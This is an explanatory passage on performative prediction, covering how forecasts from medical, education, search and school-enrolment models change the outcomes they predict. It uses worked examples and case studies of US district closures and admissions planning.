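|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing | 70 | 70 |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing | 50 | 30 |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

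The AUC is a standard measure of how well a model separates patients who survive from those who die. It is the chance that the model predicts a better outcome for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Twenty more patients die, but the AUC rises because the two groups now differ more.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. If a treatment helps every kind of patient and doctors reserve it for those with the best outlook, the AUC never falls. When doctors instead give an effective preventive treatment to the patients at highest risk, fewer of them fall ill, and that success can lower the AUC. A hospital that watched only the AUC might then withdraw a useful model. The theorems cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one.

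Another common test is calibration, which means, for example, that half of the patients given a 50% chance of survival do survive. The model in the example would fail this test, since only 30% of patients with fast-growing tumours now survive. But if the hospital then retrained the model, it would predict 30% and look accurate again. The researchers also prove that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has been useless for treatment decisions, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference.

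A self-fulfilling prediction can also prevent doctors from learning that a treatment has improved. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a model used to exclude patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival from a form of life support that oxygenates blood outside the body. If the technology improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital's records wouldn't show the improvement, because none of them would receive the treatment.

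In the 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial: giving the model to a randomly chosen group of caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Such a trial tests whether patients do better when caregivers have the model, which no test of accuracy can establish.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which predicted whether middle school students would graduate on time. Twice a year, schools received a list of their students marked green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state didn't tell schools how to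 act on the scores, and that it didn't systematically record what they did.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated the system with nearly a decade of data and found that it accurately ranked students by risk of dropping out. To see whether the warnings helped, they compared students whose scores fell just above or below a boundary between risk labels. The warnings may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers couldn't rule out that they had no effect.

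Without records of what schools did, it's hard to tell whether the warnings led to no help or to help that didn't work. The system's accuracy doesn't show which happened either. If schools had helped most of the students marked red to graduate, the label would have become a poor predictor of dropping out.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also argue that the state could target help just as efficiently without individual predictions, using only information about students' surroundings, such as their school and district. If 30 of 100 students drop out at one school and 5 of 100 at another, a programme for everyone at the first school would reach 30 of the 35 future dropouts without scoring any individual student. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that in highly segregated Wisconsin, data on whole schools or districts predict dropout as reliably as the existing system and give the state a clearer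 way to improve graduation.

The argument depends on inequality between schools. If every school had the same dropout rate, knowing a student's school would not help choose whom to support. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues therefore limit their doubts about individual predictions to places where inequality largely determines the outcome. In those places, their argument holds even if the predictions are highly accurate and schools have effective ways to help.

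*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) likewise argues that the state should judge its system by how much better it identifies at-risk students than existing policies do. A model could rank students almost perfectly and still add little if teachers already knew whom to help.

### How far can a forecaster steer people?

A forecaster can do little good or harm through steering if few people respond. In 2022, Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of this influence, called performative power. It is the largest average change in people's behaviour that a firm could cause with any of the actions open to it:

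P = the maximum over actions f of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u) over people u.

Here z(u) describes what person u does now, and z_f(u) describes what that person would do if the firm took action f. Performative power depends on how much the firm can change its predictor, whereas sensitivity measures the response per unit of change.

Suppose Oak and Elm's district currently publishes 0.6, and that any change in the forecast makes families switch schools in one direction only. The most disruptive forecast is 0, which would make 30% of families switch, so the district's performative power is 0.3. If the law required the district to stay within 5 points of the accurate forecast, its power would be 0.025. Competition would also reduce its power. If families gave equal weight to the newspaper's forecast, which stayed at 0.6, the district could get only 15% of them to switch.

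The measure was designed for digital platforms. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest that it could inform antitrust investigations, because it shows how much a platform can gain by changing what its users want instead of learning what they want. A regulator can also use it without first defining the platform's market, which is often the hardest part of such a case.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured the performative power of online search in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2024). Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, imitating changes a search engine could make to its ranking. The researchers estimated from tens of thousands of clicks that a website loses substantial traffic when its link moves down the page. Such an experiment gives a lower limit on a search engine's power, since the company could try many other arrangements. The study didn't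 establish whether any company had misused this power to steer clicks.

### Choosing a forecast for its effect

A district that knows its forecast will change families' choices could choose that forecast for the effect it would have. Fybish and Susnjak describe two opposing views set out by the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. The "appraisal" view holds that a forecast's influence can be a good thing, while the "mitigation" view holds that forecasters should model people's reactions and correct for them. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because appraisal may let values shape a model in ways that damage its credibility, and mitigation may lose real benefits.

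The case for publishing 0.4 in the Oak and Elm example is that it fills both schools and spares 100 children a rejection. The accurate forecast isn't neutral either, since it draws 100 more families to Oak than a forecast of 0.4 would. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) argues more generally that institutions should judge a model by comparing the results of using it with those of their current practice.

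The first objection is that those 100 families would choose Elm because the district had misled them about what other families wanted. Five in six of them would have got into Oak if they had asked for it under the accurate forecast.

The effect also depends on families continuing to believe the district, so a false forecast might work once but is a poor basis for a policy that has to work every year. If families notice that the forecast is always 10 points too low, they may start adding 10 points to it. They would then read 0.4 as 0.5, and 550 of them would ask for Oak. To get back to 500, the district would have to publish 0.3, which is 20 points too low. Families would learn to add 20 points, and after four such corrections, the district would be publishing a forecast of zero.

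The district can also reach the same goal honestly. If it makes the smaller improvement to Elm, x = 0.25, a forecast of 0.5 comes true and both schools fill. The improvement costs money, which a false forecast doesn't, but families choose Elm because it has become a better school.

The case for considering a forecast's effects is much stronger when several forecasts would come true. If a newspaper could forecast either calm or a bank run and be right, it has to publish one of them or neither, and it deceives nobody by choosing calm. In the town where Oak ends up with every applicant or none, depending on the district's first forecast, a forecast of 0.6 would also come true, and it would fill seats better than a forecast of all or none.

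Someone still has to decide which effects are desirable. De Unánue and Sobrino regard this as a political choice for the people with a stake in the outcome, not for technicians. In a school district, the elected board would set the aim in public. That would rule out most false forecasts, because families would have little reason to believe a forecast of 0.4 if they knew the district had picked it to keep them away from Oak.

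## A school district's planning decision, worked through

Planners have to act before they know how strongly families respond to forecasts, and in 2026 many were deciding which schools to close. US districts closed 1,156 schools in the last academic year, the most since the pandemic (ABC News, *School closures are accelerating in US, but more financial pain lies ahead*, 2026). Public school enrolment fell by about 3% between 2019 and 2024, mainly because of lower birth rates, but the number of schools only dropped back to about its pre-pandemic level, so more closures seem likely. Recent falls in enrolment are strongly associated with closure (Goulas, *Enrollment Declines and Permanent Closures in Public Schools*). Miami-Dade, for example, approved a plan to close or merge nine schools after enrolment fell by 4% in one year (Merod, *As student enrollment declines, a look at public school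 closures*, 2026).

The superintendent in Eau Claire, Wisconsin, expected to lose about 110 pupils when a large fifth-grade class moved up to middle school. The district intended to merge elementary schools but changed its plans after families organised against the merger, according to Facilities Dive.

A forecast like Eau Claire's depends mostly on how many children already live there, and publishing it can't change how many were born. Feedback is a bigger risk when a district forecasts enrolment at a single school, because families can choose another.

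### Do closure announcements drive families away?

Families do leave schools that are about to close. *Lights Off* (Han, Raymond and colleagues, 2017) tracked students at low-performing schools in 26 states. In the year before a district-run school closed, 31% of the students who could have stayed left, compared with 23% at low-performing schools that remained open. Turner's *The Announcement Runway* cites the finding that more than 30% leave early and suggests that each departure may prompt others. But the 8-point gap is more relevant, because many students leave low-performing schools anyway.

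The announcement may not have caused even that gap. Enrolment and test results at the closing schools had been falling for several years, and Han and colleagues suggest that parents may have noticed the decline and left before officials acted.

The evidence on closure itself is better. *The Fiscal Consequences of School Closures in California* (Pearman, 2026) compared districts that began closing schools between 2011 and 2019 with a weighted mix of districts that had followed similar trends. The closing districts lost about 287 more students on average, although the estimate is imprecise. Because California funds districts by attendance, they also lost revenue, which Pearman estimates at roughly $2.4 million. The number of teachers didn't measurably change, and the districts' finances didn't improve on average. A district that assumes enrolment will stay fixed when it predicts savings from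 a closure makes the same mistake as Oak and Elm's naive planner.

San Francisco came close to testing the effect of an announcement alone. On 8 October 2024, days before its annual enrolment fair, the school district listed 11 schools for closure. In Mission Local, a parent at one of the listed schools asked how those schools would recover if other parents avoided them. The district cancelled the closures ten days after publishing the list, according to SFUSD's *FAQ* (2024). KQED reports that applications across the district then rose by 10%, but the biggest surge was for transitional kindergarten, the year before kindergarten. The total also doesn't show what happened at the listed schools.

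Elementary schools met the criteria for closure if they had fewer than 260 students and ranked in the lower half on a composite score, according to SFUSD's *Resources for Families*. A researcher with the district's records could learn much more by comparing later applications to low-scoring schools just below 260 students with applications to those just above. Families had seen the list but the schools stayed open, so a difference would suggest that the listing itself affected applications. The estimate would be rough because there are so few schools.

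None of these studies and reports separates the effect of an announcement or forecast from that of the decline that led to it. A planner therefore has no good reason to assume that the response is zero, but also has no published figure to use instead.

### A plan for an unknown response strength

Suppose Oak and Elm's planner faces the same problem. Oak's share is 60% and the district's published forecast is 0.6. The planner knows that an improvement of size x at Elm directly lowers Oak's share by 0.2x, but knows only that the response strength b lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.7. After the multiplier has taken full effect, Oak's share is

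0.6 − 0.2x/(1 − b).

The target is still 50%, which fills both schools exactly.

| Size of improvement x | Long-run share if b = 0.2 | If b = 0.5 | If b = 0.7 | Largest miss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.5% | 40.0% | 26.7% | 23.3 |
| 0.25 | 53.8% | 50.0% | 43.3% | 6.7 |
| 0.22 | 54.5% | 51.2% | 45.3% | 4.7 |
| 0.15 | 56.3% | 54.0% | 50.0% | 6.3 |

The naive plan, x = 0.5, is nearly right if families respond weakly, but if they respond strongly, 733 of them eventually ask for Elm's 500 seats. With x = 0.22, neither school ends up more than 47 seats short, although Oak is 56 short in the first year.

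The planner can find 0.22 by balancing the two extremes:

1. If b is 0.2, Oak's share ends up 0.1 − 0.25x above the target. A larger improvement reduces this miss.
2. If b is 0.7, the share ends up 0.667x − 0.1 below the target, once x is above 0.15. A larger improvement increases this miss.
3. The larger of the two misses is smallest when they are equal, which gives 0.917x = 0.2 and x ≈ 0.22.

This protection has only a small downside. If b turns out to be 0.5, the ideal improvement would have been 0.25, and choosing 0.22 leaves Oak 12 seats short.

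The answer depends heavily on the upper end of the range, because the multiplier grows quickly there. If b were 0.9, an improvement of 0.22 would eventually reduce Oak's share to 16%. A planner who couldn't rule out 0.9 should start with an improvement of about 0.09.

### What each year's applications reveal

Suppose the district carries out the plan with x = 0.22, keeps publishing each year's share as the next year's forecast, and hopes to learn b from the results.

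| Year | Oak's share if b = 0.2 | If b = 0.5 | If b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 53.4% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 54.5% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| 4 | 54.5% | 51.8% | 48.9% |
| Long run | 54.5% | 51.2% | 45.3% |

The district cannot estimate b from the first year's data. Families are still looking at the old forecast of 0.6, so the share is 0.6 − 0.2x however strongly they respond to forecasts.

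In the second year they see a forecast of 55.6%, and the share becomes 0.6 − 0.2x(1 + b). The share now depends on b, but the two extremes of b give shares only 2.2 points apart. Chance alone moves the share by about 1.6 points in a typical year, so a planner who picked whichever extreme was closer to the result would be wrong about a quarter of the time. A new head teacher or a bad inspection report would raise the error rate. By the third year the extremes are 4.2 points apart.

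A bigger improvement would be more informative. With x = 0.5, the extremes are 5 points apart in the second year. But if b is 0.7, the district will by then have spent two years on a plan that will leave Elm 233 seats short.

The district could instead learn about b sooner by updating its forecast when it makes the improvement. If its best guess is that b is 0.5, it expects a long-run share of about 51% and publishes that figure straight away. The first-year share is then 53.8% if b is actually 0.2 and 49.3% if b is 0.7. This gap is twice as large as the one in the second year of the original schedule, and it appears a year earlier. The district is also being honest, since it publishes its best estimate.

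The drawback is that the first-year result now mixes the direct effect of Elm's science programme with families' response to the forecast. A share of 53.8% could mean that the programme attracts fewer families than the district expected, or that families pay little attention to forecasts. Keeping the old forecast for a year would let the district measure the programme's direct effect separately.

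### Some zones first, and reversible steps first

A larger district can compare zones as well as years. Suppose it has 20 zones, each with 1,000 families and its own Oak and Elm, and it improves Elm in ten randomly chosen zones two years before the rest. In the second year, Oak's average share is 60% in the unimproved zones and either 54.7% or 52.5% in the improved ones, depending on b. The difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points from chance alone, so the district can probably distinguish the two extreme values of b before it commits to improving Elm in the other ten zones.

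The comparison also removes the effect of anything that changes demand equally in every zone. Local events still widen the margin of error, and each zone needs its own forecast and its own applicants. Families still waiting may choose Elm because the district has promised to improve it, which would make the improvement look less effective than it is.

The uncertainty about b also affects how the district should spend its money. The ideal improvement is 0.5(1 − b), which is 0.15 if b is 0.7 and 0.4 if b is 0.2. Since the district will need at least 0.15 anywhere in this range, it can safely build that much, perhaps as a laboratory. It can provide the remaining 0.07 with something it can withdraw, such as extra buses, and add more later if the response proves weak.

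Closing a school is much harder to undo than changing a bus timetable or an attendance boundary. Austin's school district nevertheless put closures first, keeping ten for the following school year while postponing its vote on new boundaries to autumn 2026, according to The Austin Chronicle. Some districts may not be able to delay closures. Vallejo, in California, has closed a quarter of its schools since 2025 and faces a $36 million deficit. ABC News reports that some parents there are moving away or teaching their children at home. Such a district can still factor in the students it expects to lose because of a closure, and it can rent out an empty building for a few years before selling it.

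### The order of decisions

A district that takes the response seriously could work in this order:

1. State the aim as something it can measure. For Oak and Elm, this might be that neither school ends up more than 50 seats short. "An accurate forecast" would be a poor aim, since a forecast can come true while Oak turns away 100 children.
2. List everyone who sees the forecast, including officials. At Parkway West, a Philadelphia high school proposed for closure, enrolment dropped after the district changed its admission rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Supporters of another school, Lankenau, say the district limits its intake although interest has never waned. In such cases, low enrolment is partly the result of earlier decisions.
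3. Set a range for the response. Past changes in published figures can help, as can results from neighbouring districts. Where there is little evidence, the range should be wide, with particular care over its upper end.
4. Simulate the assignment with the response included. The planner predicts families' lists, assigns the seats, updates the forecast and starts again, until the forecast stops changing. The planner then repeats the whole exercise for several values of b.
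5. Test the plan on several pools of applicants, because Boston's forecasts went wrong mainly over who would apply. With x = 0.22 and 900 families, both schools eventually have room for everyone who asks, whatever b is within the range. With 1,100 families, no division between the schools can seat them all, so the district needs more seats as well as a better Elm.
6. Choose what to publish. This should be the district's honest estimate for the coming year, with the plan's effect included and a range around it. A false forecast would soon lose families' trust.
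7. Monitor at least two admissions cycles before judging the plan, and decide in advance which results would change it.

For the last step, a district could leave some zones without a published forecast. Fybish and Susnjak list such hold-out groups among the ways to monitor a model, but warn that they raise ethical questions. Families in those zones would choose schools with less information than families elsewhere.

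### San Francisco's redesign

San Francisco has done several of these things for its elementary schools, and the process has taken years. A 2018 resolution set the aims of predictability, proximity and diversity. Researchers at Stanford built a simulation tool and recommended a policy that grouped schools into zones and let families choose within their own zone. The school board approved it in December 2020 for use from 2023–24 (Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2021, *Designing School Choice for Diversity in the San Francisco Unified School District*). The start date later moved to 2026–27 (Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo, *Optimization Meets Participation*).

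On 13 October 2026, the board voted 5–2 for a different system based on neighbourhood schools. *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that parents had shown more support for an alternative that kept more choice. The final vote is due on 13 April 2027, according to the district's timetable, quoted in *School choice in San Francisco* (Roth, 2026). The system would start with children who enrol in 2028–29, ten years after the original resolution.

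The Stanford project's latest results appeared three weeks after the vote. The researchers estimated a choice model from past applications and used it to simulate assignments under different policies. Zones with reserved seats reduced the concentration of minority students in high-poverty schools and kept children close to home, but gave families less choice. District-wide choice, with reserved seats and priority for those living nearby, could reduce segregation further but made assignments less predictable. No policy was best on every aim, so the simulations could inform the board's decision, but the board had to judge which aims mattered most.

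The new system would also change how families can respond to a forecast. If every address comes with a guaranteed place at a local school, a forecast of high demand no longer gives families a reason to avoid that school. They can still move house, apply to citywide programmes such as language schools, or leave the district. A model of how families ranked schools in the past doesn't cover moving or leaving, so the district would need other evidence before April.

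Research across the bay in Oakland shows how a planner can account for families leaving the district. Rothstein, Umosen and Walters (2026), in *School Choice and Segregation*, found that kindergarten applicants were more likely to stay in the district if it offered them their first-choice school. They then simulated giving low-income students priority at high-income schools. In the simulation, this substantially reduced segregation and had very little effect on how many families stayed. Without modeling departures, Oakland's board would have had to guess whether the policy would drive families away.

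San Francisco plans to apply the new rules only to new entrants, to avoid disrupting current families. But if every neighbourhood switches in the same year, the district will have no comparison group, so it will be hard to tell whether a change in applications in 2028 came from the policy, the birth rate or the local economy. Starting in a few attendance areas would make the cause easier to identify, although families elsewhere might reasonably ask why they had to wait for a guaranteed seat.

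### The strength and impact matrix

Districts make many forecasts, and few justify this much work. Fybish and Susnjak offer a matrix for deciding how much care a model needs. It rates the model on performative strength (how much using the model changes the data later used to train or evaluate it) and performative impact (how serious the consequences of that change are). A hurricane forecast can save many lives but has a low performative impact, because it doesn't alter the storm.

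| | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low strength | Earthquake aftershocks | Demand for shop stock | One-time market exploit |
| Medium strength | Music recommendations | Online shopping recommendations | Risk scores for bail |
| High strength | Computer game characters | Surge pricing for taxis | Credit scores |

Fybish and Susnjak group these cases into three zones. When strength is low and impact is low or medium, they recommend monitoring for outside changes. When strength is medium or high but impact is low, they consider automatic retraining or optimisation safe. Whenever impact is high, they prioritise human governance over automation.

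The written definitions assign no zone to forecasts with medium impact and medium or high strength, and many school forecasts could fall into that group. One of the examples also conflicts with the matrix's definition of impact. The shop forecast gets a medium impact rating because errors lead to spoiled stock or lost sales, but an ordinary wrong forecast would cause those losses even if it influenced nobody.

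Oak and Elm's forecast is also hard to rate because its impact depends on b, the strength of the effect. Under the naive plan, Elm ends up 25 seats short if b is 0.2 and 233 seats short if b is 0.7, so a planner who doesn't know b can't be sure of the impact. The impact also depends on what the district uses the forecast for. The same forecast might do little harm in planning a bus timetable and a great deal in deciding to close a school, so it makes more sense to rate each use separately than to rate the model once.

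The matrix is most useful for closures. Their impact is high enough to call for governance whatever the strength, so a district doesn't need to measure b before it rules out leaving the decision to an automatically updated forecast. The district still needs a range for b to choose between an improvement of 0.22 and one of 0.5.
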